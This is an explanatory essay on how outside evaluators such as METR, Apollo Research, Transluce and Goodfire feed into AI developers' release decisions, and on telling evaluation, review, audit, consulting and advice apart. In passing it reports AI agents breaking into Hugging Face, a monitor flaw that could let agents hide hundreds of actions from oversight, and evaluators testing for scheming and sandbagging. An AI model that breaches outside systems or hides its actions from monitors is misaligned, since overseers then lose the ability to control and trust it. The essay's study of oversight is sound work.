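# Disclosing how outside evaluators influence AI developers' release decisions

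## Who are the outside evaluators, and where do they enter a release decision?

External evaluators are organisations outside an AI company that test its models, or the safeguards around them, and report what they find. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other developers have worked with them since about 2023. The evaluators mostly test whether a model could cause severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, by automating AI research, or by acting against the people running it. Some evaluators are nonprofits, some are businesses, and two of the best known are government bodies.

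Outside evaluators tend to deliver their work shortly before a release decision. A release decision is a developer's decision to deploy a model, whether to the public or only to its own staff, or to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then use to run and alter it). A decision to delay, restrict or cancel any of these also counts.

The public learns about outside evaluators' role mainly from the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Suppose a developer writes in a system card, "Outside experts tested the model before release." The experts may have told the company to hold the model back, or they may have looked at the results and approved. Or they may have tested an early version, sent over the scores and heard nothing more, without ever being asked about release. The sentence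 would be true in each case, so a reader couldn't tell which one happened.

### From training to the system card

Developers' release procedures vary, but OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published its own in some detail. The procedure is part of its safety framework, a published policy on which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

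During training, developers save versions of a model called checkpoints, which their staff can test at any time. Outside evaluators have had much less access. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), they often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. There were exceptions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had surveyed developers about outside testing, that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. Apollo thinks testing at the end is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. It adds that many of these risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo was by then preparing to place its own staff inside a developer,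 so it was also arguing for its own line of work. Still, OpenAI concedes much of the point in its framework, which requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, whether or not the company plans to release them.

Outside evaluators have entered release decisions mainly through capability tests, which they run in addition to the company's own. For GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators worked on early checkpoints. Those who tested biology and hacking got the model both with and without its safety mitigations, because a refusal to plan an attack reveals little about whether the model could plan one. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which may show signs of scheming or deliberate underperformance. Separately, OpenAI invited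 a panel of subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing. The experts scored how much it would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

Evaluators have little time at this stage. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, got four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, instead of the five OpenAI had agreed to, and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, lists 20 business days or more as often necessary for an independent evaluation. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which also studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Four days may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but failing to find one in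 that time is much weaker evidence that the model has none.

The company then compares the results with its thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. OpenAI first rated a model Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, which gave Astra that designation.

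Test scores do not translate neatly into definitions of that sort, so somebody has to judge whether a model meets them. Outsiders can contribute as external reviewers, who assess the developer's methods and evidence but do not produce the test results. OpenAI used external reviewers in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its staff had trained the models further to make them as dangerous as they could, to see whether a malicious user could raise them to High. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked the reviewers to criticise the method over several weeks and changed parts of it in response.

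A model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. Outsiders can test these safeguards by attacking them, which the industry calls red teaming. In practice, the steps follow a less strict order than they do on paper, because the model goes back for repairs and more tests when a safeguard fails. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that testing and fixing repeat until the developer makes its release decision.

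A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders then reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI introduced its current framework, it said the group could recommend approving deployment, evaluating further or strengthening protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees major releases, according to OpenAI's (2025) account of its safety commitments for the Paris AI summit. Everyone with a formal role in these steps works for OpenAI or sits on its board. They consider the outside evaluators' findings as evidence alongside the company's own, and an evaluator may never learn how much weight its findings carried.

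The system card comes at the end. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports evaluators' findings there "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI. Some evaluators also publish full reports on their own websites, but those who sign OpenAI's contracts must first get the company's approval. Conrad Stosz, chair of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

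### The main organisations and who pays them

The field is small, a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate that NPR quotes, and the same few names recur in system cards.

- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on a computer and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. Donations pay for nearly all of it, with a small contract from the European AI Office on top. In August 2026 METR reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. It takes no money from AI companies, but they do give it a significant amount of free model use.
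- Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers do not share. It also offers a monitoring product, Watcher.
- Transluce is a nonprofit that builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI systems and examines developers' own evaluations.
- SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models can help with dangerous biology. Its Virology Capabilities Test is one of the benchmarks that OpenAI used for GPT-5.
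- Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a private security company that tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.
- The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, and taxpayers fund it. It is also one of METR's supporters.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and likewise runs on public money. Until 2025 it was the US AI Safety Institute.

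Evaluators can also receive income from developers. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, in cash or in credits for using its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline it. OpenAI's account of the policy does not name those that decline, so readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI paid a particular assessor mentioned in a system card.

### From informal pilots to the pledges of September 2026

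The first outside tests of this kind were modest. In the first half of 2023, the team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude. That July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2023), told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had "submitted its models to independent evaluators". The METR team was presumably one of them. A senator could easily have taken the statement to mean something like a safety inspection.

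In 2024, METR clarified that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, although some people saw it as the industry's auditor. It described its work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. There was also no formal expectation that the findings would inform deployment. METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks), and it never saw the version OpenAI released, which was better at solving problems than the versions METR had tested.

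Critics complained in the same year that companies hardly used external evaluators. According to public information, METR had received no special access since its work in 2023, and the critics could find only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an evaluator before deployment, in which Google DeepMind gave the UK institute what they considered minimal access. They later corrected their account to add that Google DeepMind had also let other outside groups test Gemini 1.5 Pro for some weeks, and that these groups could switch off its safety filters. Developers did bring in outside experts for red teaming, but the critics thought this a poor substitute because such an expert might spend ten hours on a model, while an evaluation team brings test suites it has spent thousands of hours building.

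Anthropic and METR gave different reasons. Anthropic said it had to provide significant science and engineering support to work with METR. METR thought the companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than any lack of capacity among evaluators.

Outside evaluators later gained more access. In 2024, OpenAI promised to give the US institute its next model before release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. By 2025, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs were testing o3. That year METR also reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. For the review, it saw some unredacted internal documents, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees, none of which it had been able to do in 2023.

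The larger change came in 2026. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risk, as The Decoder reported. News emerged over the summer that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 12 September, Amodei urged the industry to slow AI progress and made embedding evaluators inside the developers the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) dates the same pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to the same day. Both men promised evaluators access, but not the power to stop a release, which Amodei had proposed in June to give to a government agency.

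Later that month executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The six-member team has company hardware and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and deals with how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. An evaluator could hardly have answered that question, which concerns the developer as a whole, by testing a finished model for a few days before launch.

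OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls, during training and internal deployment as well as in tests, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are still in training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Most of this work starts well before the final checkpoint, as Apollo had asked in September.

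Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. So did several researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), among them Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired and who had been its technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The critics have the better case on the wording of the pledge. Apollo's staff, for instance, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance.

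## What separates an evaluator, a reviewer, an auditor and a consultant?

Suppose a developer believes that its new model could not help a novice make a biological weapon. A biosecurity group acting as an external evaluator could run its own tests on the model and report the scores. A statistician serving as an external reviewer could read the developer's study and judge whether the results support the claim. An accountancy-style firm acting as an auditor could check whether the developer ran every test its safety framework requires, and sign a conclusion for regulators and customers. A virologist hired as a consultant could help the developer design a better study.

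Companies and journalists use the four words loosely. The table gives working definitions, built from five questions about any piece of outside work.

| | Evaluator | Reviewer | Auditor | Consultant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the question? | The evaluator, usually within a scope agreed with the developer | The developer, by putting forward a method or a claim | Stated criteria, such as a law, a standard or the developer's own safety framework | The client |
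| Who produces the evidence? | The evaluator | The developer | Mostly the developer; the auditor checks it and may run tests | Either |
| Who draws the conclusion? | The evaluator, about what its tests found | The reviewer, about whether the evidence supports the claim | The auditor, about whether the developer meets the criteria | The client, with the consultant's help |
| For whom is the work done? | The developer, and often a government or the public | The developer, and readers of the review if someone publishes it | People outside the company who need to trust it | The client |
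| Who may rely on it? | Anyone who can read the report, for the tests it describes | Anyone who can read the review, for the claims it covers | The outsiders for whom the auditor wrote the conclusion | The client only |

An evaluator and a consultant may run the same experiment on the same model, but they differ in what they do with the results. The evaluator states a finding in its own name, while the consultant gives the client material to use or ignore.

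Relying on a conclusion means acting on it without redoing the work. Readers can rely on an evaluator's report for how the model did on certain tests under certain conditions, but those results may fall far short of showing whether the model is safe to release. An auditor takes on more responsibility because its readers usually cannot see the evidence. METR was therefore right to insist in 2024 that it had not audited GPT-4.

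None of the four roles in the table makes the release decision, but all of them can influence it. Whether their input counts as advice depends on what they tell the developer, not their job title.

### The published classifications

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts third-party assessments by what they add to the developer's own work. The first function, which it calls confirmation, is to check an assessment that the developer has already made or designed. Outsiders can do this by replication testing, which means rerunning the developer's evaluations. Full replication is expensive, so they more often rerun only the evaluations whose results were surprising or close to a threshold.

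Reviewers can also do a methodology review, which examines the design of a test without running it. They might ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to build a weapon or only general microbiology, or whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive skill or a talent for puzzles. A holistic review covers the argument from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Reviewers look for gaps in the reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

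The Forum's second function is robustness, where outsiders apply their own methods. They may design their own tests, as METR and Apollo Research do, or attack the safeguards. The third is supplementation, where outsiders provide the developer with expertise or extra labor, such as by designing tests for its staff to use.

Most of this fits the table. Robustness work is evaluation, methodology and holistic reviews are reviewing, and supplementation is consulting. Replication is harder to classify because the developer chose both the question and the method, but whoever repeats a test produces new evidence, so "evaluator" seems the better word. The Forum's list has no auditor because it expressly excludes broader auditing and checks of regulatory compliance. The Forum also allows sufficiently independent employees of the developer to carry out open-ended assessments, which is a very loose use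 of "third-party".

The Forum points out that a methodology review cannot catch mistakes in how the company ran a test, so "outside experts reviewed our methods" is a weaker statement than "outside experts reproduced our results". The Forum also thinks such reviews are most useful early, while the developer can still change the design, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss study. A reviewer who prompts such changes improves the work as well as judging it, and should be wary of later vouching for the result as though it were entirely someone else's.

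Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, draws a different main distinction, between fact generation and evidence analysis. Attacking a company's safety filter to see whether it holds is fact generation, while working out what the facts in the company's risk report imply is evidence analysis. The Forum's "confirmation" includes both, since replication generates facts and holistic review analyses them.

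Shlegeris doubts that one project or organisation should both run tests and write the overall assessment, because the skills seem to him very different. He also expects that, once the risks are serious, third parties will generate only a small share of the facts that matter and companies will report the rest. An analyst would then work several steps away from any single test, and would gain little from being in the same organisation as the testers. For example, he sees no particular use in having the people who try to break into a company's network work for the organisation that writes the overall assessment.

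Shlegeris tentatively argues that combining the two brings little benefit, which is a weaker claim than that it does harm. There is also a case for combining them. The Forum wants methodology reviewers to have deep expertise in evaluation science, and people mostly get that by running evaluations. An analyst who has never tried to elicit a hidden ability from a model may not notice that the company stopped trying too early.

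He also classifies projects along several other lines:

- A reviewer comments on an analysis that the developer has made, while a producer makes its own. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which rate companies, analyse evidence but count as producers. The table above would call them reviewers, so it loses this distinction.
- Some assessors reach conclusions from facts they do not publish. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he means no insult by it and plans to find a better term. The secrets may belong to the company, as in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, or to the assessor, as in many tests for dangerous capabilities.
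- An assessor can ask whether a developer is handling today's risks or whether it is on course to handle later ones. Today's risks may look minor until shortly before they become severe, but judging preparedness requires contentious assumptions about the future.
- Some assessments make it easy to compare companies. That puts pressure on the laggards, but may also make companies less willing to share private information.
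- When a company discloses little, an assessor can give it a low score or make a best guess. AI Lab Watch at first rated Google poorly on security for this reason, and some people at Google DeepMind said they found the ratings less credible as a result.

Unpublished facts matter most when deciding who may rely on a piece of work. An expert reader can disagree with a report's conclusion if the evidence is set out, but when a favorable conclusion rests on private facts, the reader has no basis for accepting it except trust in the assessor.

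*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep, secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

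Audits vary greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 reflects best practice as of January 2026, when the paper was written, and they recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's claims and a broader look at its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

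The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 move towards AAL-2 in the access they give, but their narrow scopes fit it less well because AAL-2 calls for a more holistic assessment of the company.

Shlegeris lists the paper by Brundage and colleagues among those that don't separate fact generation from evidence analysis, and he is right that its auditors do both. But Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors who lack some expertise could subcontract or form consortia. A lead auditor could then hire one group to test the model and another to examine the network, and draw the overall conclusion itself. One audit would still include both kinds of work, but no single organisation would have to be good at everything, which answers much of the objection.

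### What a financial auditor may not do

Financial auditing has had to separate checking a company from helping it, after some expensive failures. A company's managers prepare its accounts and answer for them. The auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's position fairly under the accounting rules. Accountants call this assurance. It gives investors and lenders, who took no part in preparing the accounts, an independent reason to believe them. As a consultant, the same accountant might help the company choose a payroll system or reorganise its finance department, and would then have to satisfy only the company.

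For years, large American accounting firms sold both auditing and consulting to the same clients. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, the energy company, and about $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars a listed company's auditor from keeping that company's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or performing management functions for it, among other services. An accounting firm may still sell these services to companies it does not audit. It may also sell some other services, such as tax work, to a company it audits if the company's audit committee approves them beforehand.

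Of the prohibitions on auditors, the one against performing management functions is the most relevant to release decisions. Suppose a bank has to decide how much of a doubtful loan to write off. If the auditor picks the figure, it will later have to give an opinion on its own choice. Investors also lose the independent check they thought they had, because the same party chose the figure and reviewed it. If the figure turns out to be badly wrong, the managers can say that the auditor chose it.

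This leaves the auditor with plenty of influence. It can tell the managers that the write-off is too small and propose a correction. If they refuse and the error is large enough, the auditor must say in its published opinion that the accounts are wrong. Few managers want that, so they often change the figure before anyone outside hears about it. Auditors also routinely recommend improvements to a company's internal controls. The rules let them object and recommend, as long as the managers still decide.

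An AI auditor could follow the same pattern. It could conclude that a developer has not met the safeguards its own framework requires, and the developer would then have to decide whether to release the model anyway, knowing that the conclusion would become public. If the auditor instead chose the safeguards or the release date, it would be acting as management. A regulator with the power to stop a release differs from an auditor because it acts under the law and gives no opinion on the company's behalf. Amodei's proposal in June kept the two roles separate.

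The comparison with financial auditing is weak on criteria. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that neither they nor the client wrote for that audit. Frontier AI has few such standards, so an auditor would often have to measure a company against the company's own promises, which may be vague or undemanding. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define evaluation metrics and criteria themselves. That would stop a company from setting the criteria for its own audit, but it would also give AI auditors a freedom that financial auditors do not have, and two auditors might pass and fail the same developer. Their proposed body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, would help with this if it also set common standards.

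### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire is a startup that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. It is one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November 2026 programme. In its one-line description of the programme, OpenAI says all four are starting "to independently evaluate model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems", which is an evaluator's job.

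The longer passage on Goodfire in OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, however, gives the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". The primary audience is OpenAI's internal researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work goes on.

Goodfire describes the work in much the same way as OpenAI, so the difficulty is what to call it. In its announcement, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Goodfire says it will have "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems, which it will use to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report on the same announcement, adds that the focus is "model forensics", which means analysing a model's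 internal computations during training to find problems that ordinary monitoring may miss. It also says the results are mainly for OpenAI's own research teams.

The engagement looks mostly like consulting when judged by the five questions. Goodfire will produce evidence with its own tools, as an evaluator would, but the work is meant to help OpenAI train a better model, and OpenAI's researchers will decide what to do with the findings. Outsiders will have nothing to rely on until Goodfire publishes, and the announcements do not commit it to a verdict on any particular question.

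OpenAI also defines third-party assessments by their relation to claims. In November 2025 it described them as evaluations that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations, or provide additional evidence for them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also refers to additional evidence for claims. Debugging a training run is useful, but it does not test such claims. Apollo Research has four of them to assess, including that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert its controls. Transluce will give its view of OpenAI's alignment evaluations to the company and the public.

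Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work, and was glad that OpenAI would get the help. Both reactions seem right. It is also the work one would expect from Goodfire. When the company announced a $50 million funding round, with Anthropic among the investors, it said the money would support its interpretability platform, Ember, which it was developing "in partnership with customers".

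According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders talked to Goodfire several times over the summer while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand its security breaches. No sale followed. IT之家 reports that Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. "Independent" here means that OpenAI does not own the company, and a consultant can be independent in the same way.

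OpenAI's label has a reasonable defence. If Goodfire found, for example, that a training run had taught a model to deceive its monitors, and published that finding with its evidence, it would have evaluated the model, whatever the work's original purpose. Outsiders could rely on the finding as far as the evidence supported it. The label would fit that publication but not the months of debugging behind it. If Goodfire had also helped to fix the problem, readers would want to know that before accepting its word that the fix had worked.

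Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, disputes the independence of all four assessors. It objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve team members and choose which staff they may speak to, and that it sets different terms for each assessor. These limits are serious, but they do not turn the three assessors other than Goodfire into consultants. An evaluator that sees too little can still reach its own conclusion and explain how little it saw. People should rely on that conclusion less, and severe enough limits would make it worthless. Goodfire would still be a consultant with better access, because its engagement was set up mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

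### Organisations or engagements?

Organisations can't be sorted permanently into these roles, with METR as an evaluator and Goodfire as a consultant, because one organisation can fill several. In Shlegeris's table, METR generates facts when it tests for dangerous capabilities, analyses evidence when it reviews Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and does both in its own Frontier Risk Report. A reader told only that METR "was involved" with a model could not know whether it had worked with the model directly.

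The audience also varies by job. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This was evaluation because the researchers reached their own conclusions about OpenAI's safeguards, but most of the detail went to the company. OpenAI said it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the patches, so outsiders can rely on the evaluators' findings that the flaws existed but have only OpenAI's word that they were fixed.

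Role labels should describe a single engagement, or sometimes part of one, rather than the organisation as a whole. If an organisation spends a month helping to design a test and another month running it, using one label for both months will mislead some readers.

The best argument for labelling organisations rather than single engagements is that a firm's interests carry over from one contract to the next. A firm may evaluate a developer's model this year while hoping to sell that developer its software next year. Labelling each engagement separately would also let the developer describe each job in whatever way suited it, and few readers would work out the full relationship from the separate labels. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules for financial auditing offer a way to handle this. They let an accounting firm audit one client and consult for another, but they cover all the work the firm does for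 the same client.

AI developers could do the same by naming the outside organisation's role in each engagement and listing its other recent work for the company. In a system card, OpenAI might state that Goodfire helped its researchers monitor and debug a training run, that the findings went mainly to those researchers, and which findings Goodfire has published. If OpenAI later hired Goodfire to evaluate the finished model, it should also disclose the debugging work in that model's system card.

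## When does information given to a developer count as advice?

Even a correct label for an outsider's role does not show what the outsider told the developer about the release. An evaluator might send only a score, or it might also say that the company should delay the release. Only the second message contains advice, meaning input that recommends, explicitly or in effect, what the developer should do in a particular decision.

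Advice is separate from influence, which is the difference that outside input made to the decision. If a developer sees a bad score and cancels a launch because of it, the evaluator has had a lot of influence without giving any advice. Advice can also fail to influence the decision, as probably happened if the evaluator urged a delay and the developer launched on the planned day anyway.

Influence is also much harder to establish than advice. It depends on what the company would have done without the evaluator, and even the company's executives may be unsure of that. Advice usually leaves a record in an email, a report or the notes of a call. A system card could therefore state accurately that an evaluator recommended a delay, even if nobody knew how much the recommendation mattered.

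The words "in effect" make the definition difficult to apply. In 2025, Apollo Research explicitly advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. But an evaluator can also make its view clear without using the word "should".

### What AI evaluators have said about it

No AI evaluator or standards body seems to have published a test for telling information from advice. Their policies deal with neighbouring questions.

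METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels, which cover its relationships with AI labs and its policy work, among other things. The levels depend on how sensitive the information is, so a table of scores and a recommendation to cancel a launch could have the same level. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) covers the three subjects in its title.

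The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, covers independence, access and transparency, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it tests versions of a model as close as possible to the one the developer will deploy. It also publishes its own reports when it thinks they would help transparency. These practices affect whether a finding is sound and whether the public sees it. An evaluator could follow all of them whether it tells a developer what to do or offers no opinion.

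Governments have not settled the question either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance to third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union, but does not cover how to interpret results. That is unfortunate, because most advice begins with interpretation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June its AI Office was still seeking experts' views on how independent and how qualified external evaluators should be.

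In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the labs they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator who meets this condition can still give a lab advice.

Evaluators do describe some of their work as advice. In its 2025 *AI Action Plan comment* to the US government, METR says it has advised developers on their safety frameworks. METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications, describes its suggestions for OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments as "external recommendations". The advice was about general company policy in the first case and the design of a study in the second, not about whether to release a particular model.

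Some of what evaluators tell developers also stays private. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and prepared private reports for the companies as well as the public one. If an evaluator had recommendations for one company, a private report would be a natural place for them.

### How four bodies of law draw the line

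Other fields have had to define advice because giving it creates legal duties. Three of the examples below come from finance and one from American government.

American cities and school districts borrow money by issuing bonds, often with help from financial firms that know far more about bonds than they do. In 2010, Congress required outsiders who advise these borrowers to register. The 2013 municipal advisor rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, doesn't fully define advice, but it excludes general information that does not involve a recommendation. General information includes educational material and facts without opinions. A recommendation tailored to one city's needs, aims or circumstances is advice. The SEC's staff judge this objectively, by considering whether the city could reasonably take a message, given its content,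 context and presentation, as a suggestion to do or not do something.

A municipal advisor must register with the SEC and with the board that writes the rules for this market. It also has a fiduciary duty to any city it advises, so it must put the city's interests before its own. A firm that advises on a bond issue generally may not also underwrite it (buy the bonds and resell them to investors).

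A bank that sends a city treasurer a chart of current interest rates is providing general information. If the bank applies those rates to the city's own bonds and shows that refinancing this month would save $2 million, the new chart still contains only arithmetic, but the treasurer could easily read it as a suggestion to refinance. The bank would be wise to find an exemption before sending it.

The municipal advisor law also exempts engineers who give engineering advice, and they resemble AI evaluators more than the banks do. An engineer can tell a city that its planned water plant would be too small and stay exempt, even if the city then drops the bond issue meant to pay for it. The exemption ends when the engineer advises on the bonds themselves. An evaluator likewise has technical opinions about a model and its safeguards, and may also say what the company should do about the release.

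American stockbrokers have a similar rule about recommendations to customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, still uses guidance that its predecessor issued in 2001. Under that guidance, a broker makes a recommendation if the customer would reasonably see the message as a "call to action", or a suggestion to trade. The more closely the broker tailors the message to the customer, the more likely it is to count. Several messages that would not count individually can together amount to a recommendation, whether a person or a computer program sends them. Explicit advice to hold on to a share also counts, and an AI evaluator's advice to wait should count for the same reason.

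A broker who makes a recommendation must have a reasonable basis for thinking it suits the customer. Since 2020, an SEC regulation has imposed a stricter duty for recommendations to retail customers, requiring brokers to act in the customer's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest. The 2001 guidance discusses online search tools as a difficult case. If a customer can filter a wide range of shares by objective criteria such as price or industry, the broker has not recommended the shares that result. But the list may well be a recommendation if the broker has programmed the tool to favour shares that it trades in itself, even though the list looks the same to the customer.

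Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) distinguishes information from advice in its *Perimeter Guidance Manual*. The FCA thinks advice requires an element of opinion and is in effect a recommendation to take some course of action, while information consists of facts and figures. A fact does not become advice just because a customer relies on it when deciding. But a firm can give advice without stating an opinion if it selects its facts so that they push the customer towards one choice.

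A business that gives investment advice without authorisation or an exemption commits a criminal offence. An authorised firm must check that any personal recommendation it makes is suitable for the customer. In one of the FCA's borderline cases, a firm offers to tell a client when a share reaches a certain price. The alert is information if the client chose the price, but advice if the firm was responsible for judging what price would make it a good time to sell, even if the message is the same.

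The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when a federal agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders to get advice from the group as a whole. Under the regulations, it doesn't apply when a group meets officials to exchange facts or information, or when officials want each person's individual advice. When the Act applies, the agency must give the group a charter and a fairly balanced membership, announce its meetings in advance and, with some exceptions, open them to the public. It must also make sure that neither the agency nor any special interest improperly influences the group's recommendations.

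If an agency asks eight scientists what they know about a chemical, and each also says whether they would ban it, the agency has received eight pieces of individual advice and the Act does not apply. If officials then ask the eight to meet again and agree on a joint position, the group has probably become an advisory committee, even though its members have learned nothing new. The Act is therefore more useful for deciding which advice the public should see than for recognising advice.

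### Six criteria

Four of the criteria below come fairly directly from these laws. The other two, timing and a request for a view, fall mostly under what the financial regulators call context.

- A call to act, which includes a call to wait or to do nothing. This is objective in the sense that regulators use, because it depends on how a reasonable recipient would understand the message. The sender cannot escape by saying that it meant no such thing.
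- Fit to the decision at hand. This is objective too, since anyone with the message and the launch plan can see whether one deals with the other.
- A request for a view. A written request settles the matter, but people often ask such questions in calls that nobody records.
- Selection or framing of facts. Outsiders can check which facts an evaluator left out, at least if they have the full results. Whether it left them out to push the developer one way is a question of intent.
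- Expected reliance, meaning that the evaluator can expect the developer to act on what it says. A contract or a safety framework may show this objectively. Without one, it depends on what each side privately assumed.
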